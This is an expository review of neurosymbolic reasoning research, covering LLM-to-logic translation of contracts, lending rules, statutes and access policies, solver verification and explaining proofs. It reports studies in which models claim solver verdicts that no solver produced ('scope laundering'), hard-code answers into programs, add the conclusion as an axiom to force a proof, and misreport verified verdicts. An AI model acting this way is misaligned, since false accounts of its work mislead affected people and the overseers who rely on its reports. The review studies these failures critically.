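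The researchers compared four methods. The plain prompt gave a model the annotation guidelines and asked for a label. The structured prompt led it through the steps of a formal analysis but still asked directly for a label. In the other two methods, the model translated the text into logic, and then either the model or the solver Z3 produced the verdict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model reasons over the logic | Solver |
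|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models were more accurate than the solver when they reasoned over the logic themselves, but only three were more accurate this way than with the plain prompt. The plain prompt may have had an advantage because it contained the rules that the annotators followed. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves performance, but the structured prompt lowered accuracy for every model. All five models were more accurate when reasoning over the logic than with the structured prompt, which has the same instructions as the formal method.

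The solver beat the plain prompt only with Claude, and with DeepSeek and Llama it did worse than always answering "neutral". The Claude result is unreliable because the overall figures give the solver an error rate of 25.5 per cent with Claude's translations, but the breakdown by error type adds up to only 12 per cent. If the breakdown is right, the solver was correct 88 per cent of the time and beat every other method.

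### How much of the loss is broken code?

To use Z3, the models had to write a Python program containing their formulas, and many of these programs failed. Common faults included mixing two programming languages and using an object of the wrong type. The researchers sent error messages back to the model up to three times. If the program still didn't work, or its premise contradicted itself, they marked it invalid and counted it as a wrong answer.

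Dividing the solver's accuracy by the share of valid programs gives its accuracy when it had something to work with.

| Model | Invalid programs | Solver, all cases | Solver, valid programs only | Model reasons over the logic, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% | 60.3% | 64% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 45.3% | 59% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.6% | 48.3% | 57% | 69.1% |

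Invalid programs account for most of the solver's deficit with gpt-oss and DeepSeek, and for a little under half of it with Qwen. Claude had no invalid programs, and the figures for Llama are too inconsistent to correct for them. This correction may favor the solver too much, because the cases with valid programs may have been easier, and the models reasoning on their own might also have scored higher on them. A fair comparison would score both methods on only those cases.

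A program that fails also does less harm than a wrong verdict, because the bank can see the failure and pass the case to a loan officer. If later models write better code, the part of the loss caused by failed programs should shrink.

When the solver was wrong, it was usually too cautious, calling an entailed claim neutral. With the solver, gpt-oss made this mistake in 18.1 per cent of all cases and called neutral claims entailed in 8.2 per cent. With the plain prompt, the rates were 6.5 and 17.4 per cent respectively. A bank using the solver instead of the plain prompt would therefore more often miss a ground for refusal in its rules, but would less often act on one that isn't there.

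### Verdicts the solver never gave

Wang and colleagues also compared each model's verdict with Z3's result for the same formulas. They use the term "scope laundering" for cases where a model concludes entailment or contradiction through informal reasoning and reports it as though it had run the solver, but Z3 returns neutral.

All five models did this, at rates from 15.3 per cent for gpt-oss to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 per cent, but those programs are the clearest cases of a false report, since a program that doesn't run can't have produced a verdict.

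A loan applicant might receive a letter stating that a solver had derived her refusal from the lending rules when no solver had run. She would have less reason to question that explanation than an ordinary paragraph of reasons, because a proof is supposed to leave no room for error.

The opposite failure was much rarer. In 0.7 to 4.4 per cent of cases, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed. The models had particular trouble with constraints nested inside a larger formula, such as a "for every" inside a "there is".

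The laundering rates are harder to interpret as a measure of honesty. Wang and colleagues describe the method in one place as reasoning directly over the formulas, and in another as running the solver to produce a verdict. If the models had no solver to call, the rates partly measure how poorly they follow formal logic unaided. The rates also combine cases where the model's verdict matched the human label with cases where it didn't. Whatever the rates measure, a bank can prevent the problem by having ordinary software run the solver and record the result, instead of asking the model what the solver found.

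### Does faithfulness cost accuracy here?

Wang and colleagues see a consistent trade-off between accuracy and logical faithfulness. They argue that language models score higher because they use unstated assumptions, while the solver uses only what is stated and has too little information to reach a decision.

Their own labels make this explanation doubtful. Under the strict definitions, a claim is entailed only if it needs no unstated assumption. A model that assumes the customer list is confidential gives the wrong answer by that standard, so making assumptions should lower its score.

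A more likely explanation is that the models make up for bad translations. Suppose the premise formula uses the symbol *ThirdParty* and the hypothesis uses *OutsideFirm*. The solver treats these as unrelated symbols and returns neutral. A language model can use the names to recognize that they mean nearly the same thing, and so reach the verdict that the contract supports, even though that verdict doesn't follow from the formulas. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the solver's tendency to miss entailments.

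The translations also added content that the contracts didn't support. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request included permissions and obligations that aren't in the clause. The instructions may have encouraged such additions, and so caused some of the solver's errors, by telling models to write out background assumptions about contracts even though the labels don't allow such assumptions.

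The strict definitions also imply that the trade-off is avoidable. They define each label by which formulas can be true together, so a solver with perfect translations would be fully faithful and get every correctly labelled example right. The measured gap is between the systems available now, and better translation would reduce it.

A more lasting conflict may arise where people want the ordinary reading of a contract. The researchers moved 71 labels from entailment to neutral, and in those cases a strict solver would give a different answer from the original annotators even if every translation were perfect. To match the annotators, someone has to decide which assumptions to allow. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and ask a lawyer about them. In the earlier example, the lawyer would only have to confirm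 that the customer list is confidential and that the rival is a third party.

The solver's disadvantage extends beyond contracts. Six language models attempted four benchmarks of real-life constraint problems, where the task is to satisfy a list of requirements at once. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did worse when it translated the problems for a solver than when it solved them itself. Accuracy also fell sharply as the problems became more complex, although writing down requirements should be much easier than searching for a solution. Some models worked towards a solution in their own reasoning and then wrote it into the program as a fixed answer. Running the solver wouldn't expose this, because the solver would return the answer the model had put there.

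### Do models rig the formulas?

A model that writes the formulas could get any verdict by changing them. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The models then tried to prove or refute a conclusion from the axioms, the formulas that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can't check whether the axioms match the original problem, so a model could add the conclusion as an axiom and get a valid one-line proof.

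The researchers define gaming by its result. A mistranslation counts if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, regardless of why the model made it. They tried to provoke gaming in two ways:

- They told the model which answer to prove, and ran each problem once for "true" and once for "false". Faithful formulas should allow at most one of the two proofs.
- They gave the same instruction with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

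The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose their own answer, 94 to 98 per cent of their definite answers were right. A language model judged that only 29 of 124 wrong answers from all these runs were due to unfaithful translations. The hint may have had some effect, since 35 per cent of the errors made under it (17 cases) involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 16 per cent of the others (12 cases), but these are small numbers.

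Kim and colleagues then split the work into two steps. The model first wrote the formulas, then had to complete the proof without changing them. Kim and Lee's split between a solver and a translator had preserved accuracy on mathematics problems, but here accuracy fell. On the larger of the two problem sets, it dropped from 85.3 to 69.9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 86.6 to 76.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. One reason may be that a model stuck on the proof couldn't go back and correct its formulas.

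The split didn't make the translations more faithful either. GPT-5 broke the rule and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. A program that compares the two versions can catch added axioms, but not a translation that was wrong in both.

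One problem shows that a model can answer correctly even when its translation into logic is unfaithful. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting medals won in the host city with medals won at the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly as a fact about a place, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then wrongly answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer with a trivial proof, because it translated the premise as a fact about the Olympics, making the premise identical to the conclusion.

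The finding that gaming is rare depends on how well the researchers could detect it. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other unfaithful translations. They also didn't test the models without Lean, so their results can't show whether formal proof made the answers more accurate.

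### Translating back again

Nobody has a correct set of formulas to compare with a new translation of a statute or a lending policy. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, therefore check a translation against itself:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula *y*.
2. Without seeing the rule, it describes *y* in ordinary words.
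3. It translates that description into a second formula, *y′*.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas can ever differ, by checking whether ¬(*y* ↔ *y′*) can be true. If it can't, they are equivalent and the rule passes.

If the formulas differ, a language model identifies the first step that went wrong. The system redoes that step and the ones after it, up to three times.

The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and rule set, 45 to 67 per cent of rules passed at first, and 79 to 86 per cent passed after repair. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one. When Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the pass rates reached 91 and 95 per cent.

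A pass is only limited evidence of a good translation, because if steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, the two formulas will agree however bad the first translation was. Suppose the model translates the bank's rule about missed payments and debts but leaves out the debts, giving the formula *m* ≥ 2. An accurate description of that formula is "refuse anyone who missed two or more payments", which translates back to *m* ≥ 2. The formula passes, and the bank refuses people it should have accepted.

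The check may still be useful, because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is probably hard to translate again. To test this, the researchers had a separate, smaller language model compare each original rule with its description from step 2, and counted the rule as having drifted if the two seemed unrelated or contradictory. With both models and both sets of rules pooled, 15 per cent of the rules that passed after repair had drifted, compared with 31 per cent of those that failed.

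But repair seems to have made the formulas agree more often while doing little to preserve meaning. The pooled pass rate rose from 57 to 83 per cent, while the share of all rules that had drifted fell only from 19.0 to 17.7 per cent. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that their measure of drift is noisy on legal text, so it may have missed some improvement.

One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing which had passed the check. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed, probably because their meaning was lost when they were translated back. The sample is too small for reliable rates, but it suggests that failing the check is a poor reason to reject a translation.

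The researchers also gave the models a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms for the formulas, which the contract experiment didn't provide. Even so, every repair method failed on 26 rules. These rules often contained exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", or limits that depended on another condition. Lending rules have the same features, such as a debt limit that is higher for applicants with a guarantor.

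### Checking the reasoning and leaving the decision to the model

A solver can also check a language model's reasoning without replacing its decision. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a language model's chain-of-thought answer to a question and translates each step into logic. The solver then tests whether the step follows from what has already been established. If a step doesn't follow, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, and the solver tries again. The reasoning passes only if every step follows. Otherwise, the system reports which step contradicts an earlier one, lacks support or can't be translated.

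In one VeriCoT example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The model reasons that Charlie qualifies because he was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023, and he lives with his father. The claim that he is at most 18 doesn't follow from his birth year until VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

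The example also shows how easily people misjudge what a formula allows. Feng and colleagues write that the added premise would contradict a claim by the model that Charlie was at most 15. But the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a child of 12 satisfies both statements, so the solver would find the claim unsupported, not contradictory.

The VeriCoT experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on artificial rule puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about US tax law. The accuracy for reasoning that failed VeriCoT's check can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

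| Task | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it failed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Passing VeriCoT's check is a strong sign of a right answer on the puzzles, whose short, artificial rules translate well into logic. On the biomedical questions, passing makes a right answer only about four percentage points more likely. Most failures on all three tasks came from steps for which VeriCoT could find no support, and most of the failed reasoning still led to the right answer. A bank that acted only on verified reasoning would make fewer mistakes but would have to decide most cases some other way.

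When Claude used the feedback to revise its failed reasoning, the verification pass rates rose to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two tasks. Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on examples of Claude's reasoning. It got 51.1 per cent of the puzzles right after training on verified examples and 47.3 per cent after training on random ones. The difference on biomedical questions was smaller, at 79.7 against 78.5 per cent. In these experiments, favouring reasoning that a solver could verify did not cause the large drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues saw when they trained a model to be checkable.

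Verified reasoning can still rest on bad premises, because a language model supplies them. Another language model judged only 83.9 per cent of the common-sense premises for the tax questions acceptable. VeriCoT lists its premises, so a reader can reject a bad one, but the reader has to notice it first.

The low pass rate on tax questions in VeriCoT suggests that even tax law, much of which consists of definitions, thresholds and arithmetic, is hard to put into logic step by step. Wang and colleagues cite *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) when they object that researchers usually test systems of this kind on simplified inputs, which lack the ambiguity of real contracts.

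In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual design by having a formal reasoner control the argument and query a language model only about basic facts. The reasoner checks separately whether the model can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. The model may do both or neither, so the researchers use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable.

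Asking both questions raised a combined score for accuracy by about six percentage points on two sets of factual questions. Part of the gain came from the system declining to answer when the model was inconsistent or unsure. When the researchers applied the reasoner to 940 statements about drug safety, it found 92 contradictions that pointed to medically significant errors, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive. With this design, the language model doesn't have to translate whole rules into logic, but the conclusions are only as reliable as its answers about individual facts.

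## What does a verified proof explain, and to whom?

When a solver decides a case, its proof records every step from the formulas to the verdict. The proof is faithful to that computation by construction, so nobody needs to test its faithfulness by inserting words or mistakes.

In the loan example, *M* means that the applicant missed two or more payments, *D* that she owes more than 40 per cent of her income, and *R* that the bank refuses her. The lending rule "if *M* and *D*, then *R*" is equivalent to the clause ¬*M* ∨ ¬*D* ∨ *R*, which is true if at least one of its three parts is true. The solver takes this clause, the facts *M* and *D* from her file, and the negation of the conclusion, ¬*R*. It then applies resolution, which cancels a statement in one clause against its negation in another and joins whatever is left into a new clause.

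1. ¬*M* ∨ ¬*D* ∨ *R* and *M* give ¬*D* ∨ *R*.
2. ¬*D* ∨ *R* and *D* give *R*.
3. *R* and ¬*R* leave an empty clause, which can't be true.

A decision to lend is therefore inconsistent with the rule and the file taken together. A loan officer who can read the notation can check these lines without trusting the solver, but the applicant probably can't. Even the loan officer learns only how the refusal follows from *M* and *D*, not whether they are true.

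### Where the symbols came from

If a neural network supplied *M* and *D*, perhaps by reading scanned bank statements, the proof doesn't cover how the network derived them. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because both labels lead to the right decision. A proof that the car had to stop would then be valid but would give a red light as the reason. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

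Training can produce such labels when it checks only the final result. In another of their examples, a network is given three images of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy that rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

The bank's network might similarly record a missed payment whenever a statement shows an overdraft fee. An auditor who read only the proofs would never find this fault, or any errors in translating the lending rules into logic.

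### Proofs that nobody can read

A proof can also be too long to explain anything to a person. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle in which the player shades squares in a grid of numbers. No unshaded number may repeat in a row or column, shaded squares may not share an edge, and the unshaded squares must all connect. The solver Z3's proof that one five-by-five puzzle had only one solution was 82,438 characters long. Its proof for a 25-by-25 grid was more than four million.

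Pacheco and colleagues shorten the proofs by "staging" them. Their program proves one square at a time, starting with squares that have easy proofs, and adds each result to the known facts. On the largest grid, 618 of the 625 squares had proofs that averaged 102 characters, for a total of 63,121. The other seven depended on whether the unshaded squares connected, which is awkward to prove in symbols, so the program explained them with pictures.

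A proof's length therefore depends partly on how someone organises it. A bank could prove each ground for refusal separately, but rules with many nested exceptions may not divide as neatly as a puzzle.

### Reporting the verdict

Most applicants would see a letter, possibly written by a language model, instead of a proof. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a solver's certificate covers its verdict but not the sentence that reports the verdict to the user. They call this the narration gap.

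In one experiment, five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters reported verdicts they had been given on whether small logical formulas could be true. A separate program had confirmed every verdict, so any error came from the model's report. Under neutral conditions, only 4 of 240 reports contradicted the verdict, all of them from one Llama model. Misreports became common when misleading text appeared beside the verdict. Models often repeated the verdict correctly and then stated the opposite conclusion. Warning the models about such text reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

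Huang and Deng prove that monitoring the model's reports is no easier than replacing them. To catch every misreport, a monitor must compute the answer that the verdict implies for the user and compare the model's conclusion with it. The monitor could then print that answer instead of the model's. A bank could therefore have ordinary software fill in "refused" and leave the model to write the rest of the letter.

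The experiment didn't include large commercial models, and a rate of 4 in 240 is low for models this small. The remedy also covers only what software can compute from the verdict, so it can't determine which of the reasons an applicant needs to hear.

### Fluent descriptions and wrong predictions

A model that reports one verdict correctly may still be unreliable about what the rules imply for other cases. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested this in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, using 587 policies for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each policy is a list of rules that determines which requests to read or change data AWS allows.

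1. A language model explains a policy in ordinary words.
2. In a fresh session, the model writes a new policy from that explanation alone, then explains the new policy.
3. A program compares the wording of the two explanations, and a solver checks whether the two policies allow the same requests.
4. The model also reads the original policy and predicts its decision on 20 requests, half of which the policy allows.

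Reasoning models' two explanations seemed consistent, with a similarity of 90.7 to 96.0 per cent. But the same models correctly predicted only 59.1 to 67.9 per cent of the policy's decisions, when guessing would have got 50 per cent right.

The similarity score is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because two vague or mistaken texts can resemble each other. But the solver's results complicate the researchers' conclusion that models don't reason precisely about policies. The best model rebuilt an equivalent policy from its own explanation 93.7 per cent of the time, so its explanations must have contained nearly all the relevant content. It seems to have had more trouble applying the rules to a request than restating them. Another reasoning model did so only 36.0 per cent of the time, although its explanations were also highly consistent.

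A bank that uses a language model to describe its lending rules could have either problem. The bank can check by asking the model to predict the solver's decisions on invented applicants. It would learn little from comparing two of the model's letters.

### Which steps to mention

A short message must leave out most of a proof. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 150 proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. For each proof, the models had to pick up to three key steps, write a summary, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot or a school pupil.

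To measure where the chosen steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ lay in the proof, the researchers averaged their distance from the conclusion:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{depth}(s_i)}{\text{greatest depth in the proof}}.$$

The score is 0 if someone picks only the conclusion and 1 if they pick only the deepest starting facts. Two graduate students who did the same task averaged about 0.4 and chose steps from nearly the whole range. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion, which Jobanputra and colleagues call a near-conclusion bias.

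The last two steps of one proof about a drone derive that the drone is at warning level 5 now because it was at that level over the past two seconds, and that it was at that level because there was a warning. Several models picked those two steps. A pilot needs to hear about the damaged rotor, which comes earlier in the proof. The equivalent for a loan applicant is a letter whose only reason is that her application met a condition for refusal.

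In a 2026 extended abstract, Jobanputra and colleagues report that five people rated messages written by four of the models and by the students. The models' messages averaged between 3.54 and 3.89 for appropriateness, and the students' averaged 4.59. The researchers conclude that messages built on steps near the proof's conclusion suit readers less well. The averages fit that claim but can't establish it alone, because the students' messages may also have been better written. An expert had given the students feedback on which steps mattered, so their choices partly reflect one person's judgement. The models were also small or cheap, and stronger models might choose better steps.

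The extended abstract also tests whether the full proof helps. Two models wrote messages from either the full proof or a justification, which is a minimal set of starting facts and rules that implies the conclusion. Seven experts compared the messages in pairs.

| Subject | Message from the full proof better | Message from the justification better | Tie or no majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
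| Recipes | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Biology | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The intermediate steps helped a model describe a complicated event in the air as a risk of crashing, instead of listing positions and speeds. In biology, the intermediate steps made the messages vaguer. One message written from the justification mentioned glioblastoma, a specific cancer, while the message written from the proof referred only to cancer models. The near-conclusion bias may explain this, because the later steps of a proof often replace specific terms with general ones.

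### The smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision

A trained classifier, such as the bank's several hundred voting trees, produces no proof when it decides. But a solver can still prove that certain facts about the applicant guarantee the decision, whatever her other facts are. For a model *f* and an applicant *x*, a set of features *S* is sufficient if

$$\forall x' : \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\big) \rightarrow f(x') = f(x).$$

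A verified proof can show that a set of feature values guarantees a decision, meaning that the decision stays the same on every possible input that shares those values. The set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. This guarantee is much stronger than the sufficiency score in deletion tests, which measures how the model responds to one reduced input.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone who missed two payments (*M*) and has either high debts (*D*) or no guarantor (*N*). The applicant has all three problems.

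| Facts held fixed | Someone who shares them but gets the loan | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Low debts and a guarantor | No |
| *D* | No missed payments | No |
| *N* | No missed payments | No |
| *D* and *N* | No missed payments | No |
| *M* and *D* | Nobody | Yes |
| *M* and *N* | Nobody | Yes |

A sufficient set guarantees the decision but doesn't show which changes would reverse it. The applicant has two smallest explanations, and both are faithful. If the bank gives her only "missed payments and high debts", she may pay down her debts and still be refused because she has no guarantor.

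A program can find a minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn. It drops a feature only if a solver proves that every applicant who shares the remaining facts would get the same decision. If the program tries *N* first, it drops *N* and keeps *M* and *D*. If it tries *D* first, it drops *D* and keeps *M* and *N*. This method needs only one check per feature, but a different order might produce a smaller set.

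Even the smallest set can be too large to read. Suppose a scorecard refuses anyone with at least 51 of 100 warning signs, and an applicant has 60. The smallest explanation of her refusal lists 51 signs, and more than 14 billion lists of that length would do equally well. The phrase "whatever her other facts are" also covers impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Ruling them out can shorten the explanation, but someone has to write down which combinations are possible.

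Computing time depends on the model. For a single decision tree, a program can follow every branch compatible with the fixed facts and check whether they all lead to the same decision. For a large ensemble of trees or a neural network, each yes-or-no feature left free doubles the number of cases, so 30 free features allow more than a billion. A solver usually avoids trying them all, but no known method is fast for every such model.

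Research in 2025 and 2026 has not removed this limit. Marra and colleagues still name the computational demands of symbolic methods as one of two major challenges for systems that combine neural networks with logic, though they reject the blanket claim that these methods cannot scale. Where a full guarantee is infeasible, they suggest bounds on probabilities, proofs about single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. For example, the bank could guarantee the refusal only for applicants whose remaining details are close to hers. That guarantee would usually be easier to prove and give a shorter explanation, but it would cover fewer applicants. If a language model reads her file as free text, it is unclear what the "other features" are.

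### Summaries that a program checks

Several research groups have tried to combine a solver's precision with text that people can read. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that summarises which files an access policy opens:

1. A program converts the policy into a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the file names that the policy makes available.
2. It extracts a pattern that describes all those names. In one example, the pattern is over 4,000 characters long.
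3. A language model shortens the pattern. In the example, the short version covers music files in one folder and lyrics in another.
4. The program counts how many names, up to a length limit, the exact pattern *A* and the short pattern *B* share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\lvert A \cap B\rvert}{\lvert A \cup B\rvert}.$$

If *J* is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. The short pattern matched perfectly for 497 of 546 AWS policies but had almost no overlap for 27. A summary with a high *J* can still contain a serious mistake. If a policy gives access to 100 files and the summary omits 5 of them, *J* is 0.95, but those 5 may be the confidential ones. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews.

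Forty-one software engineers and graduate students tested the tool. In the hardest task, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. The share who correctly said that the change had removed no access rose from 39.0 per cent with the raw policies to 92.7 per cent with the tool. Everyone worked with the raw policies first, so practice probably helped, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the figure only to about 70 per cent. The improvement is good evidence that checked summaries help specialists, though a pattern of symbols would help a loan applicant much less.

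### Text written from a solver's steps

Pacheco and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek R1 turn their short puzzle proofs into ordinary sentences. Two experts rated 275 of these explanations from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged at least 4.40 for complex steps but only 2.96 to 3.34 for trivial ones, because the model's wording was often imprecise and it sometimes "overthought" a simple point. The gap may also be partly due to the three worked examples in the prompt, which were more like the complex steps. Nobody has yet reported whether the explanations help players, and the researchers describe their human studies as forthcoming.

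*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates whole chains of reasoning in a similar way. The system applies rules to the known facts until it reaches the answer, or works backwards from the question. A language model then puts the recorded steps into words. A chain counted as correct only if the answer was right and every step was properly justified.

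Working forwards, the system produced correct chains for 34.6 to 94.9 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the dataset. The low figures come from a dataset with long sentences and unstated assumptions. With GPT-5.4, the system answered 78.1 per cent of those problems correctly but produced fully correct chains for only 42.2 per cent, which means many of the right answers came with at least one unjustified step. The experiments did not test whether readers could follow or use the chains.

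### Explanations that a prover repairs

A theorem prover can also help correct an explanation that a language model has written. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations of why one statement follows from another. A language model translates the explanation into logic, and the prover tests whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model uses the prover's feedback to revise the explanation and tries again. The paper reports that its method improved this refinement by 29.5, 51.5 and 41.25 per cent on three datasets over the best earlier system.

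Those gains concern arguments that a prover accepts, and Quan and colleagues do not present them as evidence about human readers. A valid argument may also be less faithful to the model than the faulty one it replaced.

### Checking a benefit notice against the law

For someone who wants to contest a decision, whether the stated reason is lawful may matter more than how a computer reached the decision. California's food-assistance programme, CalFresh, must send applicants a notice that gives the legal basis for each decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks these notices. A language model translates the regulations and the notice's reasons into logic, and a solver tests whether they are consistent with the facts and the decision. If they aren't, the system lists the regulations involved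 in the conflict.

The researchers reconstructed 50 cases from public records of appeal hearings. In one, the agency had ended a single person's benefits because their monthly income was too high. The income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the notice passed. To create notices that should fail, the researchers kept each stated reason and reversed the decision, as in "income is over the limit, so the applicant is eligible".

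The solver classified about 98 per cent of the notices correctly, but the system was less reliable at identifying the relevant regulation. Its scores, which count both missed and wrongly listed regulations as errors, ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, out of a perfect 1.

Reversing the decision creates a contradiction that most caseworkers would notice unaided. The error in a real notice is more likely to be a wrong income figure or a missed exemption. Consistency is also a weaker requirement than proof. The income rule in the example makes everyone above the limit ineligible, but it doesn't make everyone else eligible. Ending the benefits of someone with an income of $1,500 would therefore be consistent with the rule, even though the decision doesn't follow from it. To catch the mistake, the system would also have to encode the notice's claim that the income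 was over the limit, or require a proof that the decision follows from the law.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla propose the system for agencies, oversight bodies and applicants' advocates. Their evaluation compared the solver's results with the expected ones and involved no applicants or caseworkers, so it doesn't show whether a failed check would help anyone win an appeal.
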